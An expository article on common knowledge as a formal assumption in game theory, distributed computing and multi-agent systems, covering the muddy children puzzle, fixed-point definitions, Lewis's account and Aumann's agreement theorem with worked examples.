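# Common knowledge as an assumption in multi-agent systems

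## What is common knowledge, and how does it differ from everyone knowing?

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This technical meaning differs from the everyday one, which covers anything in an encyclopedia. Game theorists, computer scientists, linguists and philosophers use the term to study agents whose best actions each depend on what the others will do.

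The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one student mentions it out loud. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on.

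### What it takes for one agent to know something

The usual formal account begins with a set of possible situations. Agent i cannot tell two situations apart if it has exactly the same information in both. In a given situation, agent i knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation it cannot tell apart from that one.

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) illustrates this with a deck of three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one card each and leave the third face down. If player 1 holds A, two deals fit what she can see, one where player 2 has B and one where player 2 has C. She knows that player 2 does not have A, because that is true in both deals, but she does not know that player 2 has B, because that is true in only one.

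*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) makes the situations more concrete for computer systems. A run is one possible execution of the system, and a point is a moment in a run. An agent's view at a point is the information available to it there, and the agent cannot tell two points apart if it has the same view at both.

Knowledge in this sense doesn't require the agent to think. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the 1995 textbook, allows even wires to know things, because the designer ascribes the knowledge from outside and the agent need not be able to compute it or answer questions about it. Under this definition, an agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property logicians call logical omniscience. This is fine for studying what an agent's information would permit it to conclude, but it is plainly false as a description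 of a person, or of a program with limited time to reason.

On this account nobody can know a falsehood, because the actual situation is always among those the agent cannot rule out. Beliefs can be false, and someone with a false belief has, in effect, ruled out the situation she is in. Common belief has the same structure as common knowledge, with "believes" in place of "knows", but a whole group can have a common belief that is false.

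### From one agent to a group

Write Kᵢφ for "agent i knows φ". Then Eφ, "everyone knows φ", is true when Kᵢφ is true for every agent i in the group. It implies nothing about what the agents know of one another. To get that, apply E again: E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ. In general Eᵏ⁺¹φ is E(Eᵏφ), and when Eᵏφ is true the group has level-k mutual knowledge of φ. Common knowledge, written C, is all the levels together:

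Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

(There is also a definition of C as a fixed point, which avoids the infinite list.)

The levels can coincide. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) consider processors that share a single memory and know only what follows from its contents. Any fact that one of them knows is then common knowledge. If instead each processor has its own memory and they communicate over a network, every level is stronger than the one below it.

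*Reasoning About Knowledge* gives a test that is equivalent to the infinite conjunction and often easy to apply. The test starts from the actual situation and steps to any situation that some agent cannot tell apart from it. The next step goes to any situation that some agent, perhaps a different one, cannot tell apart from the new one, and so on. The group has level-k mutual knowledge of φ if φ is true in every situation reachable in k steps, and common knowledge of φ if φ is true in every situation reachable in any number of steps. A chain of steps may lead to situations that every agent knows are not actual. These still matter because someone may think that someone else has not ruled them out.

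Usage varies between fields. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, points out that "mutual knowledge" in older work sometimes means what is now called common knowledge, and that economists often write "common knowledge" when they need only common belief or common certainty. Lederman uses a separate term, "public information", for the informal idea of something being out in the open between people. Whether the formal notion captures that idea is disputed.

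### Two muddy children

The standard demonstration that E and C differ is the muddy children puzzle, which was already old when J. E. Littlewood published a version of it in 1953. In the two-child case, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks if either knows whether their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly and answer simultaneously and truthfully.

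Both say no to the first question and yes to the second. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen that and, since at least one of them is muddy, would have known it was him and said yes the first time. He said no, so her forehead is muddy. Bob reasons in the same way about Alice.

What makes this a puzzle is that the father told the children something they could both already see. Call the announced fact m. Before he speaks there are four possible situations:

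| Situation | Alice cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out | Is m true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both muddy (actual) | Only Bob muddy | Only Alice muddy | Yes |
| Only Alice muddy | Neither muddy | Both muddy | Yes |
| Only Bob muddy | Both muddy | Neither muddy | Yes |
| Neither muddy | Only Alice muddy | Only Bob muddy | No |

In the actual situation, Alice cannot rule out that only Bob is muddy, and Bob cannot rule out that only Alice is. Since m is true either way, everyone knows m. But if only Bob were muddy, he would see that Alice was clean and could not rule out that he was clean too, so he would not know m. Alice cannot rule out this case, so she does not know that Bob knows m, and by the same argument Bob does not know that Alice knows it. So Em is true and E²m is false. Alice's reasoning depends on E²m when she concludes that Bob, seeing her clean, would have said yes.

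The announcement removes the last row of the table. If only Bob were muddy, he would now know it, so his answer of "no" removes that row too. The row for Alice alone also goes, which leaves only the actual situation.

Suppose the father had said nothing before he started asking. In all four situations, each child would think their own forehead might be clean, so both would say no. Because their answers would be the same in every situation, they would rule none of them out, and the children could go on saying no forever.

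Telling the children privately would not have helped either. If the father takes Alice aside and tells her m, she learns nothing, since she can see Bob. If he then tells Bob without Alice noticing, she has no more reason than before to think that Bob knows m. E²m is therefore still false, even though the father has told both children m.

### More children, and what makes an announcement public

The pattern holds for any number of muddy children. A child cannot tell apart two situations that differ only in the state of her own forehead, so each step along a chain changes one forehead. If k children are muddy, it takes k steps to reach the situation in which nobody is muddy. So before the father speaks, Eᵏ⁻¹m is true and Eᵏm is false. With three muddy children, everyone knows that everyone knows m, because Alice can see that Bob can see Charlie, but E³m is false.

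After the announcement, the first round of noes makes it common knowledge that at least two children are muddy, the second round that at least three are, and so on. If k children are muddy, each muddy child sees k − 1 muddy foreheads. After k − 1 rounds of noes, she knows that at least k children are muddy, so she must be one of them, and she says yes to the k-th question.

As Halpern and Moses note, the children need only level k for this. The father gives them more than that, because he gives them common knowledge. The puzzle therefore shows that everyone knowing a fact may not be enough, but it doesn't show that a task can require common knowledge. Their example of a task that does is the coordinated attack problem, in which no finite level is enough for two generals who must attack together but can communicate only through messengers who may not arrive.

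The father's public announcement gives the children common knowledge, which takes more than each child knowing that the others heard him. *Introduction and Overview* shows this with an example in which every child has secretly planted a microphone on every other child, and the father speaks to each of them in private. Each child then knows that all the others have heard, but they do not have common knowledge. For Alice and Bob alone, the microphones would be enough, since they lacked only level two. With three muddy children, they are not enough, because Alice knows that Bob heard and that Charlie heard, but she does not know that Bob knows that Charlie heard.

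A public announcement makes m common knowledge because it puts the children in a situation where they all know both that m is true and that they are in that situation. Every level of mutual knowledge follows at once, so nobody has to work through the levels one by one, which would arguably take for ever.

This takes a lot for granted. *Common Knowledge and Common Belief* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge, 2009) describes a public announcement as something said aloud when it is already common knowledge that everyone present is awake and listening. The announcement therefore relies on existing common knowledge to create new common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* adds that the speaker must be telling the truth, since otherwise the result is only common belief. Even a small doubt can prevent common knowledge. If Alice thinks it possible that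 Bob thinks it possible that Charlie missed the announcement, she cannot answer yes to the third question, even if Charlie heard it and Bob knows he did. Most people who hear the puzzle assume the unstated common knowledge without noticing.

### Where the concept came from

David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they all know what to expect from one another, but this describes everyone knowing (E) rather than common knowledge (C). The sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical treatment in a 1967 technical report that became Friedell (1969), *On the structure of shared awareness*. It models sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks…" with an algebra of belief operators. David Lewis introduced the term and gave the first full philosophical analysis in his book *Convention*, also in 1969. His analysis is about what people have reason to believe, and he later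 called the term "unfortunate" because what it refers to need not be knowledge or even true. Stephen Schiffer defined common knowledge in the language of epistemic logic in 1972.

Aumann brought the idea into economics in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), apparently without knowing of the earlier work. Halpern and Moses applied it to computer networks, first in a 1984 conference paper. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues remark, half in jest, that economists commonly believe Aumann was first and philosophers commonly believe Lewis was.

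### Specifications, games, equilibria and priors

A specification formally describes a system, its agents and what the agents must do. Designers normally state requirements for the system as a whole, but each agent can act only on its own view, so what agents know about one another matters to engineers.

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Two spouses who have lost each other in a four-storey department store are playing a game with at least four equilibria, because each does best to go to whichever floor the other chooses. Neither spouse can work out which floor to try from the equilibria alone.

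A common prior is a single probability distribution that all the agents start from before they receive private information. An agent's posterior is her probability after updating on that information. Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. The posteriors can differ if each person only knows the other's, as Aumann showed with a counterexample small enough to check by hand.

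Suppose there are four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that the state is 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Ben learns only whether it is 4. If the state is 1, Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, because he cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart. Ann knows Ben's posterior because it is 1/3 in both states she considers possible, and Ben knows Ann's because it is 1/2 in every state. But Ben thinks the state might be 3, in which case Ann could not rule out state 4, where Ben's posterior would be 1. So Ben does not know that Ann knows his posterior. Ann and Ben know each other's posteriors and still disagree, and the theorem does not apply because those posteriors are not common knowledge.

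When a theorist or designer assumes that the rules are common knowledge, one can ask what the assumption means, what would fail without it, and whether any real group of agents could satisfy it. These questions need separate answers because a result may require an assumption that no agents can satisfy. Halpern and Moses, for example, hold that simultaneous coordinated action requires common knowledge and that practical distributed systems, strictly speaking, cannot attain it.

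## Why is common knowledge defined as a fixed point?

The infinite list Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ … makes it clear what common knowledge is, but nobody can check every term, or even write the list down in an ordinary logic, where every formula is finite. It also poorly describes how common knowledge comes about, since the father's announcement of m gives the muddy children every level at once. Halpern and Moses express the resulting state of knowledge, S, with the equation S = E(m ∧ S).

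Common knowledge of any fact φ solves an equation of this form:

X = E(φ ∧ X)

That is, X is true in exactly those situations where everyone knows both φ and X. Because X appears on both sides, several different statements may satisfy the equation, so a definition of common knowledge has to specify which one is meant.

### One equation, many solutions

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged. For example, 0 and 1 are the fixed points of squaring. Here the inputs are statements, each treated as the set of situations in which it is true. The function f takes a set X to the set of situations in which everyone knows φ ∧ X. The solutions of the equation are the fixed points of f.

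One solution is "false", the statement that is true nowhere. Nobody can know a falsehood, so E(φ ∧ false) is also false and the two sides match. Another solution is common knowledge of φ and any other fact together. Suppose it is common knowledge that the instructor will be late and that the room has changed. Then everyone knows that the instructor will be late, and everyone knows that the two facts together are common knowledge. So C(late ∧ room changed) solves the equation for "late", but it is too strong to define common knowledge that the instructor will be late.

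"False" is the least solution, because it corresponds to the empty set, which is a subset of every set. Common knowledge of φ is the greatest solution. It contains all the others, so every solution implies Cφ.

The equation for common knowledge has a greatest solution because f is monotone, meaning that if A lies inside B, then f(A) lies inside f(B). This holds because the smaller set corresponds to the stronger statement, and anyone who knows the stronger statement also knows the weaker one. Not every equation of this kind has a greatest solution. For example, X = not X has no solution.

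The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a greatest fixed point for any monotone function f on sets. To prove it, call a set X supported if X ⊆ f(X), and let U be the union of all the supported sets. Each supported X lies inside U, so X ⊆ f(X) ⊆ f(U), and hence U ⊆ f(U). Applying f to both sides gives f(U) ⊆ f(f(U)), so f(U) is supported and lies inside U. Therefore U = f(U). Every fixed point is supported and so lies inside U, which makes U the greatest fixed point.

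### Five states worked through

Suppose there are five states and two agents, A and B. A's information divides the states into the cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, and B's divides them into {1}, {2, 3}, {4} and {5}. An agent cannot tell apart two states in the same cell. The fact φ is true in every state except 4.

To find the greatest fixed point, start with the set of all five states and apply f until nothing changes.

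1. The first application gives Eφ. B knows φ in states 1, 2, 3 and 5. A does not know φ in state 3, because A cannot rule out state 4. This leaves {1, 2, 5}.
2. In state 2, B cannot rule out state 3, which has just dropped out. This leaves {1, 5}.
3. In state 1, A cannot rule out state 2, which has now dropped out as well. This leaves {5}.
4. In state 5, both agents know exactly which state they are in, so nothing more drops out.

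So φ is common knowledge only in state 5. The procedure finds the largest fixed point. The full set it starts from contains every fixed point, and because f is monotone, so does the result of each step.

The only fixed points here are the empty set and {5}. If there were a sixth state in which φ was true and which both agents could recognise, the equation would have four solutions: the empty set, {5}, {6} and {5, 6}. Only {5, 6} contains every state in which φ is common knowledge.

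The reachability test gives the same answer. φ is false only at state 4, so the result depends on how many steps it takes to get there.

| State | A cannot rule out | B cannot rule out | Fewest steps to state 4 | What the group has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | 3 | E²φ, but not E³φ |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Eφ, but not E²φ |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | φ is true, but A does not know it |
| 4 | 3 | – | 0 | φ is false |
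| 5 | – | – | No path | Cφ |

In state 1, B knows the state exactly and A knows that it is 1 or 2, so both know it is not 4. But this is not common knowledge, because A thinks the state might be 2, in which case B would think it might be 3, in which case A would think it might be 4.

Aumann's definition uses the meet of the two partitions instead of iteration or chains. The meet is the finest partition that doesn't split any cell of either. Here A's partition puts 1 and 2 in one cell and 3 and 4 in another, and B's puts 2 and 3 in one cell, so the meet is {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}. An event is common knowledge in a state if it contains the whole cell of the meet in which that state lies. So φ is common knowledge only in state 5, because it contains {5} but not state 4, which belongs to the other cell.

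Self-evident events explain why these methods agree. An event is self-evident if everyone knows it whenever it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists have also called such events "public events" and "common truisms". The self-evident events are exactly the cells of the meet and their unions, and the solutions of X = E(φ ∧ X) are exactly the self-evident events that lie inside φ. So φ is common knowledge when a self-evident event that implies φ has happened.

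### How proofs use the definition

Two principles do most of the work in proofs about common knowledge. Halpern and Moses call them the fixed-point axiom and the induction rule:

- **Axiom:** Cφ is equivalent to E(φ ∧ Cφ).
- **Rule:** from "φ implies E(φ ∧ ψ)", infer "φ implies Cψ".

By the axiom, Cφ is a solution of the equation, but the axiom alone cannot single out common knowledge, because "false" is also a solution. The rule identifies common knowledge as the greatest solution. Its premise amounts to φ being a supported set for the equation X = E(ψ ∧ X), and the greatest solution contains every supported set.

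The premise of the rule has to be true in every situation, not just the actual one. In state 1 of the example, φ is true and everyone knows it, but φ is not common knowledge. The rule does not apply because the implication from φ to Eφ fails in state 3.

Theorists use the rule to show that a group has common knowledge. For the muddy children, φ is "the father has announced m to all of us together" and ψ is m. Fagin and colleagues prove a more general result, that agents who act simultaneously have common knowledge that they are acting. In a handshake, for example, neither person can be shaking hands unless the other is. Each person can tell that she is shaking hands, and since the two actions happen together in every run, she also knows that the other is. So whenever they are shaking hands, everyone knows that they are, and by the rule they have common knowledge that they are shaking hands.

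The axiom is more useful for showing that a group lacks common knowledge. Suppose φ is common knowledge at some point in a run. Then each agent knows that it is, so φ is also common knowledge at every point that some agent cannot tell apart from this one. The same argument applies at each of those points, so φ is common knowledge at every point that a chain of such steps can reach. If a chain reaches a point where φ is not common knowledge, then φ was not common knowledge at the start either. The axiom also implies that no agent can know that φ is common knowledge before the others do, so they must all come to know it at the same moment.

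### Barwise's three views

The logician Jon Barwise distinguished three views of common knowledge in *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988). On the iterate view, common knowledge is the infinite list. The fixed-point view treats the circularity as basic, and makes precise an informal proposal by Gilbert Harman from 1977. On the shared-environment view, people have common knowledge because of something about the situation they share.

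Lederman illustrates a shared environment with a case from the philosopher Jane Heal. Two people are dining together when a loud quarrel breaks out at the next table, and one catches the other's eye and grimaces. The scene includes the quarrel and the fact that both diners are taking in the scene. More exactly, people share the information that p if there is some S such that S is true, S entails p, and S entails that everyone knows S.

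The levels follow from S one at a time. S entails that there is a quarrel and that both diners know S. If the diners know everything that follows from what they know, then S also entails that both know there is a quarrel, which is the first level. Since both know S, they also know that both know there is a quarrel, which is the second level. The same reasoning gives the rest.

The three views agree in models like the one with five states, where S is just a self-evident event inside p. If p is common knowledge, Cp can serve as S. Barwise nevertheless argued that no two of the views are equivalent, contrary to what most people had assumed. He thought the fixed point was the best analysis of the intuitive notion, and that the shared environment helped explain how people use common knowledge.

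Since Barwise, authors have repeatedly proved that the list and the fixed point are equivalent. Their proofs do not contradict him, because they rely on assumptions about knowledge that he rejected. He considered those assumptions false for knowledge, but not so implausible for merely having information, at least in finite situations.

### When the list and the fixed point come apart

The fixed point always implies every item on the list, but the converse needs an extra assumption. If every item is true, then everyone knows φ, everyone knows Eφ, everyone knows E²φ, and so on. For the list to solve the equation, everyone must also know the infinite conjunction of these facts.

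If knowing a fact means that it is true in every situation one cannot rule out, then anyone who knows each of infinitely many facts also knows their conjunction, because the conjunction is true in all of those situations too. The two definitions are therefore equivalent in every model described so far that treats knowledge this way, whether the model has finitely or infinitely many situations.

The definitions can differ if an agent can believe several things without combining them. Lismont's *Common Knowledge* (1995) models such agents by specifying which propositions an agent believes in each world, and requires only that she believe whatever follows from any single proposition she believes.

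Lismont's counterexample uses the real numbers from −2 to 2 as worlds and gives all the agents the same beliefs. Unusually, these agents believe a logical truth only in the worlds from −1.5 to 1.5. They believe that they all believe it only from −1.25 to 1.25, and each further level narrows the range again, towards −1 and 1. All the finite levels are therefore true together exactly in the worlds from −1 to 1. But the agents believe that the world is in that range only in the worlds from −0.5 to 0.5. So in world 0.9 every finite level is true, but the agents don't believe that all the levels are true.

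One could respond by adding "everyone believes the whole list" as a further item and continuing from there. In Lismont's example, this leaves only world 0, and finally no world, so by the fixed-point definition the agents never have common belief in the logical truth. *Iterative and fixed point common belief* (Heifetz, 1999) shows that even this extension does not generally recover the fixed point. In a logic where agents combine their beliefs, including infinitely many of them, common belief is equivalent to all the finite levels taken together. In the weaker logic where they may not do so, common belief implies every level, including those beyond all the finite ones, but none of these levels implies common belief.

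The economist Kets studied players who can reason only to a finite depth, and found that they can attain common belief in the fixed-point sense more easily than the iterated definition suggests. The two definitions also differ for some variants of common knowledge in which agents can learn a fact at slightly different times.

Where the definitions differ, Halpern and Moses choose the fixed point because proofs need the fixed-point axiom. If the list were the definition, the agents in world 0.9 would have a common belief without believing that they have it. The axiom would then fail, and so would every argument that moves from "φ is common knowledge" to "everyone knows that φ is common knowledge".

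### Lewis's reasons to believe

David Lewis's definition resembles the shared-environment view, but it is about what people have reason to believe. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, quotes it in full. For Lewis, φ is common knowledge in a population if some state of affairs A holds and meets three conditions:

1. Everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
2. A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
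3. A indicates to everyone that φ.

A indicates something to a person if, given reason to believe that A holds, she would *thereby* have reason to believe that thing. Without the word "thereby", A would indicate to her everything she already had reason to believe, however irrelevant. Lewis called A a basis for common knowledge.

In an example from Stephen Schiffer, Ann and Ben sit facing each other at dinner with a conspicuous candle on the table between them. This state of affairs is the basis A. By conditions 1 and 3, Ann has reason to believe that there is a candle. By condition 2, A indicates to Ann that Ben has reason to believe A. If she has reason to think that Ben draws the same conclusions from A as she does, A indicates to her that Ben has reason to believe that there is a candle. Since she has reason to believe A, she has reason to believe this about Ben. Repeating the argument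 with "Ben has reason to believe that there is a candle" in place of "there is a candle" gives the next level.

Vromen points out that Lewis never proved that the step about Ben follows from his definitions. Lewis relied on the idea that people have reason to believe they share background information and standards of inductive reasoning. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden filled the gap in 2003 by interpreting a person's reasons to believe as whatever is true within a logic of reasoning that she accepts. They assumed that if A indicates something to Ann, she has reason to believe that A indicates it to Ben. They also assumed that if A indicates to Ann that Ben has reason to believe A, and she has reason to believe that A indicates φ to Ben, then A indicates to her that Ben has reason to believe φ. These assumptions let them derive every level.

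Vromen objects that this interpretation leaves no room for conflicting reasons. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which was a reason to believe he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which was a reason to believe he was not. A person can have both reasons, but a consistent logic cannot contain both conclusions. Vromen's own reconstruction treats reasons as objects that people can reason about, and it also makes Lewis's argument valid. The objection is a good one about reasons in general, but it matters little in a case like the candle, where no reasons conflict.

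Lewis's definition does not require anyone to have infinitely many beliefs, because it uses reasons to believe, and having a reason to believe something is not a mental state. Ann can have reason to believe the hundredth level without ever thinking about it. Lewis held that people come to believe what they have reason to believe if they are rational enough, so an actual person may stop after a few levels.

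### Can a finite mind have infinitely many beliefs?

Common knowledge as usually defined seems to require this. The psychologist Herbert Clark, whom Lederman quotes, rejected iterated common belief as an account of people's mental states because "it requires an infinitely large mental capacity".

Under the fixed-point definition, a single state implies all the levels of knowledge, so nobody has to acquire them one by one. This explains how something with infinitely many consequences can have a finite description, but it doesn't show that people believe all those consequences. For that, they would have to be logically omniscient, which people are not. Without this idealisation, they only know something from which each level follows.

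The philosopher Margaret Gilbert dealt with the problem by giving each person an imaginary "smooth-reasoner counterpart", who has unlimited time, memory and reasoning ability and can work through every level. But Gilbert did not explicitly claim that people know whatever their counterparts work out. The difficulty doesn't arise in this form for computer systems, because designers ascribe knowledge to a processor from outside.

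Lederman replies that people already have infinitely many beliefs. He believes, for every whole number n above zero, that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly n times. This defeats the objection as Clark states it, since a finite mind can evidently hold infinitely many beliefs.

A more limited objection remains. The beliefs about Santa Claus are all about equally easy to understand and all follow from one simple belief, that nobody has ever seen him, whereas beliefs about what others know get harder to understand with each level. Lederman himself cites experiments in which people were essentially at chance when remembering reports that involved six nested attitudes. He also acknowledges that a defender of common belief would need to identify the corresponding basic belief. A belief about the shared environment is an obvious candidate, but whether someone who has it also believes the hundredth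 level depends on whether people can believe a statement they couldn't follow if they heard it.

Robert Stalnaker argues that it would be harder to stop at some finite level of belief than to have every level. On his view, believing something means having ruled out the possibilities in which it is false. Someone who had six levels of belief but lacked the seventh would have to keep open a possibility that differed from the others only at the seventh level, and would strain to represent such a subtle distinction. Lederman doubts that keeping a possibility open takes any effort. For all he believes, there could be any number of creatures on other planets, and leaving all those possibilities open takes him no effort.

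In a system with finitely many states, a finite part of the infinite list is enough for common knowledge. In the example with five states, E³φ was already the same as Cφ. Fagin and colleagues cite a general result by Michael Fischer and Neil Immerman that common knowledge is equivalent to Eᵏ, for some large enough k, when each agent has only finitely many possible local states. If the agents in such a system cannot attain common knowledge, they cannot attain that finite level either, so the obstacle cannot be the infinite length of the list.

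## Why do specifications of multi-agent systems assume common knowledge, and of what?

Designers and theorists usually write common knowledge into the specification as an assumption rather than derive it from what agents do. What they assume to be common knowledge varies by field.

| Specification | What it takes to be common knowledge | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Game | The players, actions and payoffs, and often the prior and the players' rationality | Players can work out what the others might do |
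| Distributed protocol | Every fact that is true throughout every run | Processors can draw conclusions from the messages they receive |
| Dec-POMDP | The model of the environment and every agent's policy | The designer can fit each agent's policy to the others' |
| Joint intention | The team's goal and each member's commitment to it | Members can rely on one another not to stop without warning |

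### Games and Wilson's complaint

A player's best action depends on what she expects the others to do. What they do depends on which game they think they are playing, and perhaps on which game they think she thinks they are playing. Many game theorists concluded that the game must be common knowledge, because a specification that left out any of these beliefs would not determine how anyone should play. Aumann wrote in 1987 that such a model would be "insufficiently specified, and the analysis incoherent". Aumann and Brandenburger quote this remark and withdraw it in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995).

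Real players often don't know one another's payoffs. In 1967–68 John Harsanyi showed how to model this by giving each player a type, which determines her payoffs and her beliefs about the other players' types. Players don't know one another's types, but the possible types and their probabilities are normally common knowledge. This turns uncertainty about the game into uncertainty about types within a larger game whose structure all the players know.

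The economist Robert Wilson criticised assumptions of this kind in 1987, in a passage that *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) discusses. Wilson accepted that the rules of trading are presumably common knowledge. But he called game theory deficient to the extent that it assumes the same of, for example, "one agent's probability assessment about another's preferences or information". An auctioneer can read out the rules to a room of bidders, but not one bidder's estimate of what a painting is worth to another.

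Economists who follow the Wilson doctrine look for rules that work whatever the participants believe about one another. In a sealed-bid auction for a painting where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder's best bid depends on what she expects the others to bid. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who knows what the painting is worth to her can do no better than bid that amount, regardless of what she believes about the others.

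The complaint has less force when one designer builds all the agents, because she can give them all the same prior. It applies again when the agents have different designers, or when one of them is a person, as in models of human-AI assistance. Wilson accepted that the rules are common knowledge, but Gonczarowski and Moses doubt even that. If the participants are slightly uncertain about when the others heard the rules, announcing the rules does not, strictly speaking, make them common knowledge.

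### Whatever is true in every run

In a distributed protocol, some common knowledge follows directly from the definition. If φ is true at every point of every run, then every agent knows φ at every point, so Eφ is also true at every point. By the same argument, E²φ, E³φ and so on are true at every point.

The designer decides which runs the model contains. If she includes only runs in which messages take one or two seconds to arrive, then this is common knowledge, even though no processor ever sent another this information. The number of processors is common knowledge for the same reason, and so is the fact that they all follow the protocol, if no run contains a faulty one. The content of a particular message varies from run to run, so it doesn't become common knowledge in this way. Gonczarowski and Moses show that the sender and receiver may never have common knowledge of the content when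 neither can tell whether the message took one second or two.

This kind of common knowledge requires no communication, but it depends on the model being accurate. Suppose a real network takes three seconds to deliver a message, longer than the model allows. The processors are then in a run that the designer left out, and what the model describes as their common knowledge is false. At best they had a common belief. To check the assumption, an engineer has to ask whether anything can happen that is not in the set of runs, and the agents cannot answer this by exchanging messages within the model.

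### Shared policies and joint intentions

A Dec-POMDP describes a team of agents that each observe only part of the state. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster et al., 2018) uses the standard version. At each time step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. The current state and the combined actions determine the team's shared reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's policy determines how it acts given its own past observations and actions. The designer may compute or train all the policies together, with access to the full state and every agent's history, provided that each agent can later act on its own history alone.

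Before a run starts, the designer can therefore give every agent a copy of the model and of everyone's policy. An agent that only carries out its own policy needs neither, because the designer has already used them to make the policies fit together. But an agent needs its teammates' policies to learn anything from what they do, just as the muddy children need to know how the others reason to learn anything from a "no". This condition is easy to meet when a team has one designer, but not when an agent has to work with an unfamiliar partner.

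In *Teamwork* (1991), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque made common belief, which they call "mutual belief", part of what it is to be a team. They asked how a convoy differs from several cars that happen to be driving the same way. In their account, a team has a joint persistent goal when its members mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved and that they all want to achieve it. Each member also stays committed until they all mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

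Suppose one member of a search party finds the lost hiker. She knows the search is over, but if she simply goes home, the others may search all night. In Cohen and Levesque's account, she no longer has to look for the hiker, but she is still committed to trying to establish a mutual belief that he is safe. The definition explains why team members must message one another, without needing a separate rule for each occasion. Read literally, it also means that a team cannot properly finish until it attains mutual belief, which is a problem if radio messages can get lost.

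### Why common knowledge of opinions forces agreement

Aumann's theorem shows how much can follow from common knowledge. If agents have a common prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the agents have quite different evidence.

Aumann called the result mathematically trivial given the right framework. Let p be the common prior, q₁ and q₂ the two agents' posteriors for an event A, and M the cell of the meet that contains the actual state.

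1. M is a union of whole cells of the first agent's partition. Call them P₁, P₂ and so on.
2. Because her posterior is common knowledge, it is q₁ in every one of these cells. So p(A ∩ Pⱼ) = q₁ p(Pⱼ) for each j.
3. Adding these equations together gives p(A ∩ M) = q₁ p(M).
4. M is also a union of the second agent's cells, so the same argument gives p(A ∩ M) = q₂ p(M).
5. Both posteriors therefore equal p(A | M), the probability of A given only what is common knowledge.

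The example of Ann and Ben, who knew each other's posteriors and still disagreed, shows where the proof needs common knowledge. M contains all four states. Ann's posterior is 1/2 in all of them, but Ben's is 1/3 in states 1 to 3 and 1 in state 4, so step 2 fails for him. His average over the four states is 1/2, the same as Ann's, but his posterior in state 1 is 1/3.

The theorem also assumes that each agent knows how the other gets her information. Aumann argued that this loses no generality, because a full description of a state includes what each person learns in it. The common prior is a stronger assumption. Harsanyi defended it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this argument merely restates the assumption.

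One well-known consequence, due to Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, is that rational traders with a common prior should not speculate against each other. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) gives the example of a stock. If someone offers to sell it to you for $50, the offer is evidence that she knows something that makes it worth less, so you should no longer want it at that price.

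People do trade and knowingly disagree. Aumann thought this might be evidence against the common prior, but not conclusive evidence, because even people who respect each other may suspect each other of systematic errors in forming probabilities. In that case it is not common knowledge that both update correctly, so the theorem does not apply.

### Exchanging opinions until they agree

The theorem doesn't explain how posteriors become common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis explained this in 1982 with a model in which two agents take turns announcing their current posteriors. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) describes how the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have announced a different posterior, then updates their own posterior and announces it.

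One announcement is sometimes enough to bring two agents to agreement. *Agreeing to Disagree and Dilation* (Zhang, Liu and Seidenfeld, 2017) gives an example with four equally likely states arranged in a square. One agent knows the row, the other knows the column, and each assigns a probability to the state being bottom right. If the state is actually top right, the first agent's probability is 0 and the second's is 1/2. When the first agent announces 0, the second can tell that the state is in the top row and also says 0.

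Ann and Ben take longer. They want to know the probability that the state is 1 or 4. Ann can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Ben can tell only whether it is 4. The actual state is 1.

| Announcement | What the listener can conclude | States not yet publicly ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/2 | Nothing, because she would say this in every state | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Ben: 1/3 | The state is not 4, because he would then say 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
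| Ann: 1/2 | The state is not 3, because she would now say 0 | 1, 2 |
| Ben: 1/2 | Nothing new | 1, 2 |

Ann says 1/2 twice, but Ben learns something only the second time. In between, Ben has told her that the state is not 4, so if she were in {3, 4} she would now know that it was 3 and would no longer say 1/2. Ben can rule out {3, 4} only because he knows Ann's partition and knows that she understood his announcement. The agents are using each other's numbers as evidence about hidden observations rather than bargaining towards a compromise.

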